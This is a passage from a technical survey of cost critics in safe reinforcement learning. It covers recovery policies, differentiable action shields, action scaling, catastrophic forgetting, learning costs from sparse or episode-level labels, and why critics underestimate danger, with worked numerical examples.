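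Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the check keeps the discounted risk below the threshold if the critic is exact, the practice data cover every state and action that comes up later, and every safe state offers a safe action. They did not impose these strong conditions in their experiments.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

SQRL chooses among actions that the task policy proposes, but in a dangerous state all of them may be unsafe. Recovery RL, the method for which Thananjeyan and colleagues developed their safety critic, trains a separate recovery policy for these states. The task policy optimizes only for reward. When the critic's risk estimate for its proposed action exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

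The recovery policy takes over when the critic's predicted risk crosses a threshold, and it learns to choose actions with low predicted risk. The slope of the critic's predictions determines which way it steers, so a critic with the wrong slope can trigger the recovery policy in time and still lead the agent in the wrong direction. One version of the recovery policy follows the slope directly. Another learns a model of how the environment changes and plans several steps ahead, adding up the predicted risk over those steps.

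The task policy also has to learn from steps it did not control. Thananjeyan and colleagues record the policy's proposed action in the training data instead of the recovery action, as if the proposal had led to the result. The policy then learns that certain proposals make no progress on the task. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

Before training, the researchers deliberately collected examples of failure. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. In the object-extraction tasks, where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling others, they steered the gripper towards the blocks and added noise to its movements. The table shows how much data this produced and how often the recovery policy was already in control when the trained system violated a constraint.

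| Task | Steps collected beforehand | Unsafe states among them | Recovery already active at a violation (direct / planning version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% / 86% |
| Object extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 95% / 98% |
| Object extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 55% / 27% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% / 58% |
| Physical robot arm with a camera | 6,000 | 649 | 0% / not run |

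In plain object extraction, the critic's value nearly always crossed the threshold, but the agent failed anyway. Either the recovery policy chose poor actions or the value crossed the threshold too late, and the figures don't show which. On the physical arm, the value had not crossed the threshold at any of the violations, so the problem was the value relative to the threshold.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared ways of using a critic fairly directly by giving the same pretrained critic to Recovery RL, SQRL and several Lagrangian methods. Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in six simulated tasks, and three times as many on the physical arm. The comparison somewhat favours Recovery RL, because they tuned the critic's discount and threshold for it and then reused those values for the other methods. The violation count also excludes the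 deliberate failures used for pretraining. Collecting those failures seems to have been worthwhile, since performance was much worse without pretraining, but 1,000 recorded steps were enough for object extraction.

A more recent scheme hands control to a policy already known to be safe. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent tracks its cost during each episode and follows its own policy until a pessimistic critic indicates that it must switch to the safe policy to stay within the budget. This critic predicts the safe policy's cost, so its target doesn't shift as the learning policy changes. Other systems hand over control when the critic's prediction is uncertain rather than when it predicts danger.

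### Correcting an action smoothly

A hand-over replaces the whole action, even when a small change would be enough. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) instead make the smallest change to the action that their critic predicts will be enough. They tested the method on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot.

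At each step, the critic predicts whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps. Five networks each give a safety score, and the system averages the most pessimistic 40 percent. A safety filter then limits how fast the score can fall. With the settings used, the next score must be at least halfway between the current score and a margin of 0.5, so a score of 0.9 can fall no lower than 0.7 in one step.

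If a proposed action u₀ falls short of the required score by m, the filter executes

u = u₀ + m · g / ( ‖g‖² + σ²/k ),

where g is the slope of the score with respect to the action, σ is the disagreement among the networks and k is a constant, 1,000 in their experiments. Setting σ aside, a shortfall of 0.1 and a slope of 0.5 move the action by 0.2. If the critic's slope were only 0.25, the same shortfall would move it by 0.4. A shallow slope therefore makes this filter overreact, whereas in a Lagrangian method it weakens the push towards safety. If the slope has the wrong sign, the filter moves the robot closer to a fall. The σ term matters mainly where the slope is almost zero, and there it prevents enormous corrections.

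The formula is differentiable, so the policy can train with the filter in place. An extra loss keeps corrections small by pulling the policy's proposals towards the filtered actions. Small corrections matter because the formula uses a linear approximation of the score around the proposed action, which becomes less accurate as corrections grow.

Ju and colleagues trained on flat ground and tested with noisy actions, stronger shoves and uneven terrain. Under frequent action noise, the standard policy almost always failed, while the filtered one still completed many episodes. They compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, and 25 steps (half a second) worked best overall. One step gave too little warning, and 50 made the filter too cautious. But their list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it is unclear which horizon produced the main results.

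The paper also compares its critic with SafeFall, a predictor designed to switch a falling humanoid to a protective policy. In tests with shoves on flat ground, the critic gave warning an average of 30 steps before a fall, compared with 12 for SafeFall. The critic missed 8 percent of unsafe episodes and raised false alarms in 7 percent of safe ones, while SafeFall missed 17 percent and raised false alarms in 2 percent. These error rates don't fit the accuracy of about 62 percent that the paper reports for both predictors, so they are best treated as approximate. A filter that makes gradual corrections needs an early signal with a usable slope, whereas a switch can work with a late, abrupt one.

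In another test, errors in a simulator's predictions caused false alarms. This version of the critic rated only states, and used the simulator to predict the state each action would lead to. On uneven ground with strong shoves, these predictions were sometimes wrong. During one run, the score of the predicted state fell to about 0.5 while the score of the actual next state stayed close to 1, and the filter altered actions that needed no correction.

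### Shrinking actions by predicted cost

Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, published at a control conference in 2026, use a simpler kind of correction. A network called a regulator multiplies each component of the action, such as the force at one joint, by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. It trains to minimise

β · Q_C(s, ρa) − λ · log ρ,

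where the log term is summed over the components and λ is a fixed weight, not a Lagrange multiplier. The first term favours smaller actions where these lower the predicted cost. The second grows without limit as ρ approaches 0, so the regulator can't avoid cost by stopping the robot altogether.

This method also depends on the critic's slope, so a constant error in the critic doesn't change the best ρ. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, the weights β and λ don't adapt to the measured cost, so the actions stay too large if the slope is too shallow.

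Dawood and colleagues assume that smaller actions are safer and that doing nothing is safe. This assumption suits their benchmark, because five simulated robots incur cost only for moving too fast. It would not suit the braking car described earlier, which must brake hard to be safe and would crash if that action were scaled down. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids part of this problem by scaling down only actions that head towards a constraint.

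The regulator greatly reduced cost in its benchmark. On the two-legged Walker2d robot, PPO with a PID multiplier accumulated 126 times as much cost during training as one version of the regulator. Safety Editor, a method that trains a second policy to rewrite unsafe actions, came much closer. It accumulated only 1.2 times as much cost as the regulator on HalfCheetah, and about half as much as another version of the regulator on Walker2d. Each result averages three runs. When Dawood and colleagues added noise to a robot's sensors and movements, the total cost after a million steps rose from 412 to 849 at the highest noise level, and the return fell from 2,571 to 1,510.

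### The same error under different methods

A small example shows how much the method matters. A robot chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, and its reward equals its speed. The true risk of a collision is 0.1 + 0.4a² and the limit is 0.2, so the best speed is 0.5. One faulty critic predicts 0.4a², which has the right slope but is 0.1 too low at every speed. Another predicts 0.15 + 0.2a², which is correct at a speed of 0.5 but has only half the true slope. The table shows the true risk once the robot has settled on a speed. The weights for action scaling are chosen to give a speed of 0.5 with an accurate critic.

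| Method | Critic 0.1 too low everywhere | Critic with half the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, multiplier uses measured cost | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lagrangian, multiplier uses the critic's average | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Rejection above 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Action scaling with fixed weights | 0.20 | 0.30 |

When the critic has half the slope, both Lagrangian versions reach the right speed only because the multiplier rises from 2.5 to 5. Until then, the robot drives too fast. CPO also settles at 0.20 with either critic, but the half-slope critic can make it overshoot. Starting from a speed of 0.4, CPO would calculate that a speed of 0.58 just meets the limit, but the true risk at that speed is 0.24.

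A linear correction like that of Ju and colleagues can leave the risk above the limit even when the critic is accurate. If the robot proposes full speed, the slope at that point implies that slowing to 0.625 is enough, but the true risk at that speed is 0.26.

None of the methods in the table works when the critic's slope is reversed. A critic that predicts 0.25 − 0.2a² is exactly right at the best speed, but it predicts less risk at higher speeds. Under all four methods, the robot then drives at full speed, where the true risk is 0.5. If the multiplier uses measured cost, it keeps rising in response, and each increase strengthens the robot's incentive to drive at full speed.

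## Training the critic when violations are rare or labelled late

A cost critic learns from examples of violations, but an agent produces fewer of them as it becomes safer, so the critic can become worse at predicting dangers it once predicted well. Often the only label is a supervisor's verdict on a whole episode, which does not show which steps led to the bad result.

### How agents forget catastrophes

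In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that agents kept returning to catastrophes they had already learned to avoid. The agents used the deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm, in which a neural network predicts each action's long-run reward and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The network trains on random batches of past steps stored in a replay buffer.

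In Adventure Seeker, a purpose-built game, a player moves left or right on a hill that rises to the right. The reward at each step equals the player's position, from 0 to 1, and a player who goes past either edge falls off. A simple rule solves the game, which is to go right below a certain height and left above it. The DQN soon found a good policy and stopped falling. With further training it collapsed to a policy that always moved right and began to fall again. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failure, although a perfect policy exists.

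Lipton and colleagues trace this to the training data. If the buffer holds only recent steps, the catastrophes drop out of it once the agent has avoided them for long enough. The network's predictions near the edge can then drift uncorrected. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it leaves the buffer along with the step it was recorded for.

Keeping every past step only slows the process. Suppose 100 of an agent's first 10,000 steps are catastrophes and no later step is. After a million steps, catastrophes make up 0.01 percent of the buffer, and only about one in 40 random batches of 256 steps contains any.

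Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm puts the states just before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The danger buffer keeps every state, which is feasible because catastrophes are rare. Each training batch for the fear network takes half its states from each buffer. The algorithm subtracts λF(s′) from the value that the DQN learns to predict. Here F(s′) is the fear network's output for the next state, and λ is a fixed weight, not a Lagrange multiplier.

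In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear permanently stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari games, agents with intrinsic fear lost fewer lives in Asteroids and learned much faster in Freeway, but in Seaquest they lost about as many lives as the plain DQN while scoring higher.

The fear radius, the number of steps before a catastrophe that the algorithm counts as dangerous, strongly affected the results. With a short radius in Cart-Pole, some training runs went well while others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear network flagged danger exactly five moves before each failure, too late to recover the pole. A radius of 20 worked better. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling the catastrophic states more often without adding a fear network, but this did no better than the plain DQN, because the agent also needed labels on the states leading up to a catastrophe.

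### Keeping violations in the training data

Later systems also use a protected store. Ju and colleagues, whose filter for a four-legged robot appeared in the previous section, keep separate buffers for safe and unsafe steps and draw from them in a fixed ratio. They argue that otherwise the critic would overfit to the current stage of training and forget earlier kinds of failure. *Real-DRL* (2025) instead increases the share of corner cases in the batch as the machine gets closer to its safety limit, and uses only corner cases when the machine is marginally safe.

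Training on balanced batches makes the critic overestimate the probability of danger. Suppose dangerous states make up 1 percent of an agent's experience but half of its training batches. A network that fits these batches perfectly outputs 0.5 for a state whose true chance of being dangerous is 1 percent, and 0.9 for one whose true chance is about 8 percent. The network still ranks states correctly, so its output can still steer the agent, but a threshold that treats the output as a true probability would be far too strict.

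Old violations can also mislead the critic, so Srinivasan and colleagues trained theirs mainly on recent steps. An old crash is still good evidence that hitting a wall is unsafe, but it is poor evidence about the state five steps earlier if the driver has since learned to brake. Early in training, their critic overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions, including ones that would have led to more reward. They therefore calculated its training targets with actions from the unfiltered policy.

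A buffer can also hold too narrow a range of actions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot whose critic trains only on data from a policy optimized only for safety. Such a policy may never grasp the bag the robot is supposed to move, so the critic has almost no data on dragging the bag along the table, but a safety filter relies on the critic to judge such actions. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) use nearby, more confident predictions to interpolate cost targets for regions with little data.

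Another option is to label more states as unsafe. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) replaces the original cost with a generated function that must label between 10 and 30 percent of the data as unsafe. In one box-pushing task, the first version of the function flagged any state within 0.3 metres of a hazard or 0.45 metres of a pillar. This covered only 2 percent of the samples, so the function had to be revised. A wider margin gives the critic many more unsafe examples to learn from, but the critic then predicts how often the agent will come near a hazard rather than how often it will violate the constraint.

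### The safety paradox

In the 2026 paper that defined the constraint decay function for random policies, Yang and colleagues argue that in safe reinforcement learning, a policy's data contain fewer violations as the policy becomes safer. The critic then becomes less accurate, which makes the policy that relies on it less safe. They call this the safety paradox. In ordinary tasks with rare rewards, by contrast, an agent that improves finds the reward more often and so gets more data about it.

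Their theorem concerns a critic that estimates the constraint decay function F by simulation. From a given state, it runs the policy K times, records the number of steps N until the first violation in each run, and averages γ^N. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected relative error satisfies

E[ |F̂ − F| / F ] ≤ |ln γ| · σ / √K + (ln γ)² · σ² / γ^μ.

Both terms grow with σ, and the second also grows with μ. A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so μ rises by definition. Yang and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, σ cannot fall.

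The proof uses the fact that the time to reach a hazard varies more when the agent is farther away, because the agent has to pass through more stages and each takes a random amount of time. At any given state, a safer policy moves away from the hazard more often, so the agent more often ends up where the remaining time is highly variable. As long as the agent still approaches the hazard at least half the time, the direction of its next step also becomes less predictable.

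One step of this proof has a gap. It assumes that changing the policy in one state leaves the time to violation from the other states unchanged, but an agent that backs away may have to pass through the changed state again. The conclusion does hold in the random walk that Yang and colleagues use as an illustration. An agent on a line starts L cells from a hazard and moves towards it with probability p, or away from it otherwise. The variance of N is

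σ² = L · 4p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)³.

(The paper has L² in place of L, as if the agent took the same time over every cell. The times are independent, so their variances simply add.)

The table compares two policies that start 10 cells from the hazard, with K = 100 and γ = 0.97, the cost discount in the paper's experiments. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, calculated exactly for this walk.

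| | Reckless (p = 0.9) | Safer (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean steps to a violation, μ | 12.5 | 50 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 2.7 | 34.6 |
| True value of F | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Typical relative error | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| Upper bound from the theorem | 1.8% | 521% |

An upper bound that grows does not by itself show that the error grows. Here the error does rise as the policy becomes safer, but by a factor of about eight, while the bound rises by a factor of almost 300. The bound's second term doesn't contain K, so it stays at 510 percent however many runs the critic averages, whereas the real error shrinks towards zero as the number of runs increases.

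The theorem also excludes the policies that matter most in practice. It requires N to have a finite mean, so it applies only to states from which the agent is certain to commit a violation eventually. It therefore doesn't cover the cautious policy in the corridor example, which enters the hazard 0.8 percent of the time and otherwise leaves for good.

In 100 runs from the start of that corridor, the cautious policy has a 45 percent chance of never reaching the hazard, which would make its estimated risk zero. The typical relative error is 111 percent for the cautious policy and 6 percent for the reckless one, but the typical absolute error is smaller for the cautious policy, at 0.9 percentage points compared with 4.4. A check against a fixed threshold depends on the absolute error, so the safer policy is easier to judge at the start of the corridor.

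The cautious policy reaches the cell next to the hazard in about 4 of 100 runs, and the reckless policy reaches it in 81. The cautious policy's true risk from that cell is 20 percent, but an estimate based on 4 visits is typically off by 20 percentage points. The reckless policy's estimate, based on 81 visits, is typically off by about 3 points. The paradox therefore also appears in absolute terms at this cell, because the safer policy collects less data in dangerous places. The theorem holds K constant, so it does not account for this effect, which is probably the more important one.

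Yang and colleagues extend their argument informally to critics that learn from one-step updates and to critics of expected cost.

### A second policy that looks for violations

Replaying rare violations more often does not produce new ones. Yang and colleagues' feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI) therefore adds a second policy, with its own critic, trained to maximise the discounted chance of a violation. This policy starts acting when the first policy's critic rates more than 95 percent of recent samples as feasible, and it then collects half of the new data. FDPI uses the same total amount of data as other algorithms.

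The critic still has to predict what the first policy would do, so the algorithm gives each run of the second policy an importance weight, which is the probability of the recorded actions under the first policy divided by their probability under the second. In the corridor, suppose the second policy moves towards the hazard with probability 0.5 at each step, and the first, cautious policy with probability 0.2. The second policy reaches the hazard in 12.5 percent of runs. Each of these runs has a weight of (0.2 / 0.5)³ = 0.064, and 0.125 × 0.064 gives 0.008, the cautious policy's true risk. With 100 runs of the second policy, the typical error is 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 100 runs of the cautious policy.

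The weights can become tiny over long episodes. For example, a ratio of 0.9 at each of 200 steps gives a weight below one in a billion. The algorithm therefore limits the KL divergence between the two policies in both directions. The limit of 5 in the main experiments is loose, since it allows the weight to shrink by a typical factor of about 148 at every step. If the second policy diverged that far, its data from later in an episode would have almost no effect.

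Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Eight were navigation tasks with the Point and Car robots, and six had speed limits for walking, running or swimming robots. Averaged over all tasks, FDPI had the lowest cost of nine algorithms, and its return nearly tied for the highest with that of the version without a second policy. On the Goal task with the Point robot, adding the second policy cut the average cost from 0.61 to 0.09 unsafe steps per episode, while the return fell slightly, from 26.5 to 25.8. These costs are for the first policy only and exclude violations by the second policy, which searches for them.

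Near the end of training, violations made up less than 1 percent of the buffer in nearly all tasks without the second policy, and about ten times that share in most tasks with it. The buffer could hold all two million steps of the training run, so old violations stayed in it but became a smaller share as new steps were added.

The researchers measured the critics' errors in four navigation tasks on 100,000 states that the trained policies visited. They calculated the true values from what happened later in each trajectory (the recorded sequence of states and actions). The errors formed a narrow peak around zero with the second policy and were more spread out without it. This result supports the practical claim better than the theorem does, because the theorem's σ belongs to the first policy and adding a second doesn't change it. But the comparison pools all states, so it doesn't show how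 much the critic improved close to hazards.

Collecting more violations does not always help. When the second policy became active at a feasible share of 50 percent instead of 95, the average cost over eight tasks, as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's, rose from 0.003 to 0.020. Raising the KL limit from 5 to 10 increased the average to 0.060. Most of that increase came from the task in which the Car robot pushes a box, where the return also collapsed.

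The remedy needs a simulator because the second policy damages things on purpose. Yang and colleagues say they designed it for agents that finish training before real-world use. A policy that seeks violations can find only the hazards that the simulator contains.

### When one label covers a whole episode

So far, each unsafe step has come with its own cost. In practice, a supervisor may just stop a car that gets too close to another. The record then shows where the episode ended but not which earlier decisions caused the problem. Credit assignment is the task of tracing an outcome back to the steps that caused it.

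Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, address this in the offline setting, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out. Each unsafe trajectory ends at its first violation and has a total cost of 1, while each safe one has a cost of 0. The method, called RCI, has three stages:

1. A sequence model, here a recurrent neural network, learns to predict a trajectory's total cost from the states and actions so far.
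2. The increase in this prediction from one step to the next becomes the cost of that step. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up to the true total.
3. A standard constrained algorithm trains on the data with these new costs.

Suppose an unsafe trajectory has four steps and the model's predictions after them are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
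| Original cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction after the step | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | |
| Increase in the prediction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| New cost, with correction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

The third step, perhaps a sharp lane change, now carries half the cost. Costs can also be negative. If a car has a near miss, the predictions might be 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the true total is 0. The new costs are 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, so the agent gets credit for the escape.

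The sequence model is itself a kind of cost critic because it predicts future cost under the policy that collected the data. Each new cost measures how much a step changed that prediction. If the model is perfect, the new cost equals the step's effect on the probability of an eventual violation.

Gelo and colleagues prove that the new costs leave the constrained problem unchanged. Each trajectory's costs still add up to the same total, so every policy has the same expected cost, the same policies satisfy the budget, and the best one is the same. This holds even if the model predicts badly, because the final correction removes any error in the sum. But the proof depends only on the total, so it doesn't show that the costs land on the right steps. It would also hold for a model that put the whole cost on the first step. The training objective scores only the prediction for the complete trajectory,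 so a model could also do well by recognising the final unsafe state and leaving the whole cost where it was.

### Whether the equivalence survives discounting

The proof adds up costs without discounting, but the paper defines the constraint with a discount factor below 1. Moving cost to an earlier step then makes it count for more. With γ = 0.9, the original cost in the table is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 at the start of the trajectory. The new costs are worth

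0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.729 × 0.2 = 0.831.

With a budget of 0.8, a policy that always produced this trajectory would satisfy the original constraint but fail the new one. The near miss, which originally had no cost, now has a discounted cost of 0.062. The equivalence therefore holds only without discounting.

A small change to the formula would restore it. If c_t is the original cost of step t and Ĉ_t is the prediction after that step, the new cost could be

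c_t + γĈ_t − Ĉ_{t−1},

with the prediction set to 0 before the first step and after the last. In the example, this gives 0.09, 0.17, 0.42 and 0.20, and the discounted total is again 0.729. With γ = 1, the formula gives the same costs as RCI.

In both examples the error makes the agent more cautious, because the cost for a danger comes before the violation or the escape. The error is modest for short delays. With γ = 0.99, moving a cost 20 steps earlier makes it count for 22 percent more.

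A second difficulty, which remains even without a discount, is that the new cost of a step depends on everything that happened before it, while an ordinary critic takes only the current state and action as input. Two cars might be in the same position behind a truck, one after a gentle approach and the other after a sharp swerve to which the model has already assigned a cost. The critic learns an average over the two histories in the dataset. A new policy that reaches the same position mostly by swerving would need a different average.

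### What redistribution achieved

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. For each task, they collected 5,000 episodes with policies that ignored safety. The comparison methods used the same offline algorithm with no cost, the original cost at the final step, or the output of a classifier trained to recognise steps from unsafe trajectories.

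RCI cut violation rates roughly fivefold across the two tasks. On the highway, its return did not differ significantly from that of the agent that ignored cost, but with only a few training runs, the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. For each method, the researchers tried five budgets with three policies each and reported the policy with the fewest violations. The results therefore describe each method at its best, and someone with only a fixed dataset would have no safe way to identify that policy.

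Maps of the critics' predictions on the highway suggest why RCI worked. The critic trained on the original costs predicted almost no cost except at the final unsafe position, even where the car was already dangerously close to another. With the classifier's costs, the critic predicted cost only slightly earlier. With RCI, predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic.

RCI also tolerated imperfect labels better than the other two sources of cost. Violations increased less when the researchers shifted the stopping point by up to 15 steps and, in a separate test, when they reversed the safety label of 20 percent of trajectories.

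Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the sequence model finds associations rather than causes. If most unsafe episodes in a dataset began in heavy traffic, the model could assign cost to being in traffic as well as to driving badly in it.

*SafeMIL* (2025) needs even less labelling. It learns from a few trajectories labelled undesirable and a large unlabelled collection, and needs no reward or cost for individual steps. It uses multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a group of examples instead of each one. In the paper's tests, its median safety performance was 3.7 times better than the best alternative's.

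### Asking a labeller during training

A fixed dataset cannot cover every state that a new policy will reach. Two other methods collect more labels from a labeller while the agent trains.

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, assume that nobody has specified the cost or the budget. The labeller only states whether a trajectory was acceptable overall. Their method, TraCeS, gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the product of the scores is the estimated probability that the trajectory is safe. Scores of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 1 give a probability of 0.45, and the third step accounts for most of the drop. Unlike in RCI, a later step can never make up for an earlier one, because no score can exceed 1.

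Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that a standard algorithm can handle. The cost is the negative logarithm of each score, so the costs in this example are 0, 0.105, 0.693 and 0. The budget is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, which is meant to keep at least 90 percent of trajectories safe. Without discounting, this constraint is stricter than necessary, so a policy that satisfies it also reaches the 90 percent target if the scores are accurate.

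Low and Kumar then discount the costs, which removes the guarantee. Suppose every step scores 1 except step 300, which scores 0.5. The estimated probability of safety is 0.5, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted cost is only 0.034, well within the budget. Discounting therefore makes TraCeS too lenient about late dangers, whereas it made RCI too cautious in the earlier examples.

The inferred costs also depend on how trajectories are labelled. In the experiments, a script labelled a trajectory unsafe once its true cost passed 25. The inferred cost usually peaked just after that point, with smaller spikes at other unsafe steps. The same contact with a hazard could therefore receive a low cost early in an episode and a high one later. To allow for this, the cost critic takes a learned summary of the trajectory so far as an extra input, so it represents how close the agent is to using up its cost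 allowance as well as how close it is to a hazard.

TraCeS limits labelling to trajectories whose scores are especially uncertain. It also mixes old data into each round of retraining to prevent forgetting. Labelling every trajectory instead made little difference to the results.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduced the earlier method, RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), for problems where the budget is known but the cost is not. A labeller marks a segment of a trajectory unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. The algorithm copies that label to every step in the segment and trains a cost model to classify single steps. This avoids the unstable training that comes from multiplying hundreds of probabilities together. If each of 500 steps has a 99 percent chance of being safe, the product is below 1 percent.

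A truly unsafe step always gets the right label, because it never appears in a safe segment, but a safe step can be labelled unsafe. If a safe stretch of road appears in 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones, the model gives it a 37.5 percent chance of being safe and assigns it a cost of 1. With enough feedback and a perfectly fitted model, all errors are of this kind, so a policy that meets the budget under the inferred cost also meets it under the true cost. A trained network does not guarantee this, particularly in states that no labeller has seen.

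Chirra and colleagues reduce the number of queries by showing the labeller only trajectories with enough new states. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, the agent came within 80 percent of the performance of the best PPO-Lagrangian run, which had access to the true cost.

The saving was much smaller where hazards were small. In the Goal and Push tasks, the robot touches an obstacle so briefly that a label on a long segment gives little information about which step was unsafe, so Chirra and colleagues used segments of one step. On the Goal task with the Point robot, the labeller received an average of 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. That is about 7.9 million labels, too many for a person to supply but feasible for a script. The driving tasks also needed single-step labels, because the untrained policy drove so badly that every longer segment would have been unsafe, leaving no safe examples.

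Low and Kumar compared RLSF with TraCeS on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a true budget of 25. Only RLSF was given the budget.

| Task | RLSF reward / cost | TraCeS reward / cost | Trajectories labelled, RLSF / TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 3,244 / 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 39.9 / 2.6 | 41.1 / 19.8 | 3,422 / 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 7,479 / 4,005 |
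| CarCircle2 | 13.7 / 20.2 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 7,601 / 4,341 |
| Ant | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 9,036 / 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 | 4,349 / 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,611 / 17.1 | 6,690 / 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 15,227 / 5,735 |

TraCeS stayed within the budget on all eight tasks and needed fewer labels than RLSF on six. RLSF often left most of the budget unused, which is consistent with its tendency to overestimate cost, but it earned more reward at a lower cost on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The comparison includes none of the Goal, Push or Button tasks, where violations are brief and credit assignment is hardest. In both papers, the labels came from scripts with access to the true cost, so the results don't show how well either method would work with labels that contain human mistakes.

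Forgetting also occurs in RLSF, but with a different result from the one Lipton and colleagues observed. When Chirra and colleagues kept only the latest 100,000 labelled steps, or about two rounds of data, the agent became too cautious. They suggest that overestimates of danger persist because the agent stays away and never collects the evidence that would correct them. When the cost model underestimates a danger, the agent goes there and gets new labels that correct the mistake, though it commits further violations in the process.

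## Why cost critics underestimate danger, and how this is corrected

Cost critics tend to underestimate cost, even when their training data contain many violations. An agent that tries to avoid cost prefers actions with low predicted cost, and some of these predictions are low only because the critic is wrong. Researchers correct this by raising the critic's predictions, adding extra cost near hazards, or limiting how the agent explores. If the predictions become too high, the agent may stop exploring and never find a safe way to do its task.

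### How choosing the lowest estimate creates a bias

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions, each with a true expected cost of 1. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each estimate is unbiased. But the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, which averages about 0.23, even though that action's true expected cost is still 1.

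In general, if Q(a) is the true cost of action a and e(a) is an error that averages zero, then

E[ min over a of (Q(a) + e(a)) ] ≤ min over a of Q(a).

The lowest estimate is never higher than the estimate for the truly safest action, which is right on average, so the lowest estimate tends to be too low. This bias grows with the number of actions. In the example, the lowest of two estimates averages 0.72, and the lowest of 100 averages −0.25, even though a cost can't be negative. If the critic is wrong by the same amount for every action, choosing the lowest estimate adds no bias.

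A robot with continuous controls can't compare a list of actions, so its policy follows the slope of the critic's predictions instead. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved for reward that this produces the same kind of bias. For cost, let Q̂ be the critic's estimate, π̂ the policy after a small update based on Q̂, and π the policy after an ideal update based on the true cost Q. Each update gives the lower cost by its own measure. If the critic does not overestimate the cost of π, it follows that, on average,

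Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q(π) ≤ Q(π̂).

The critic therefore underestimates the cost of the policy that it helped to produce.

In a Lagrangian method, this effect gets stronger as the multiplier λ increases. Suppose the ten actions also have predicted rewards that vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the agent maximises predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost. The chosen action's predicted cost averages 1.00 when λ is 0, 0.46 when λ is 1 and 0.25 when λ is 5, although its true cost is 1 in each case.

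### How the error spreads

A critic learns partly from its own predictions, so if it underestimates the cost of one state, the Bellman update passes the error to the states that lead there. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a critic's estimate equals the expected discounted sum of each future reward minus the error left over at that step's update. The same holds for costs. If each update leaves the prediction too low by b, the critic underestimates the total cost by b/(1 − γ).

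Small errors can therefore add up to large ones. An agent that is unsafe on 2.5 percent of its steps has a discounted future cost of 0.025/(1 − 0.99) = 2.5. If each update is too low by 0.01, the critic predicts 1.5.

Reward critics tend to overestimate because the agent looks for high rewards. Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard algorithm on two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops, and found that it clearly overestimated its future reward. A constrained agent can overestimate the reward and underestimate the cost of the same action.

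Fujimoto and colleagues add that errors spread less when they make an action look bad, because the policy then avoids that action and its value rarely enters later updates. By this reasoning, overestimating cost is a milder error than underestimating it. But overestimates can also last longer, as Chirra and colleagues suggested for RLSF.

### Bias in trained critics

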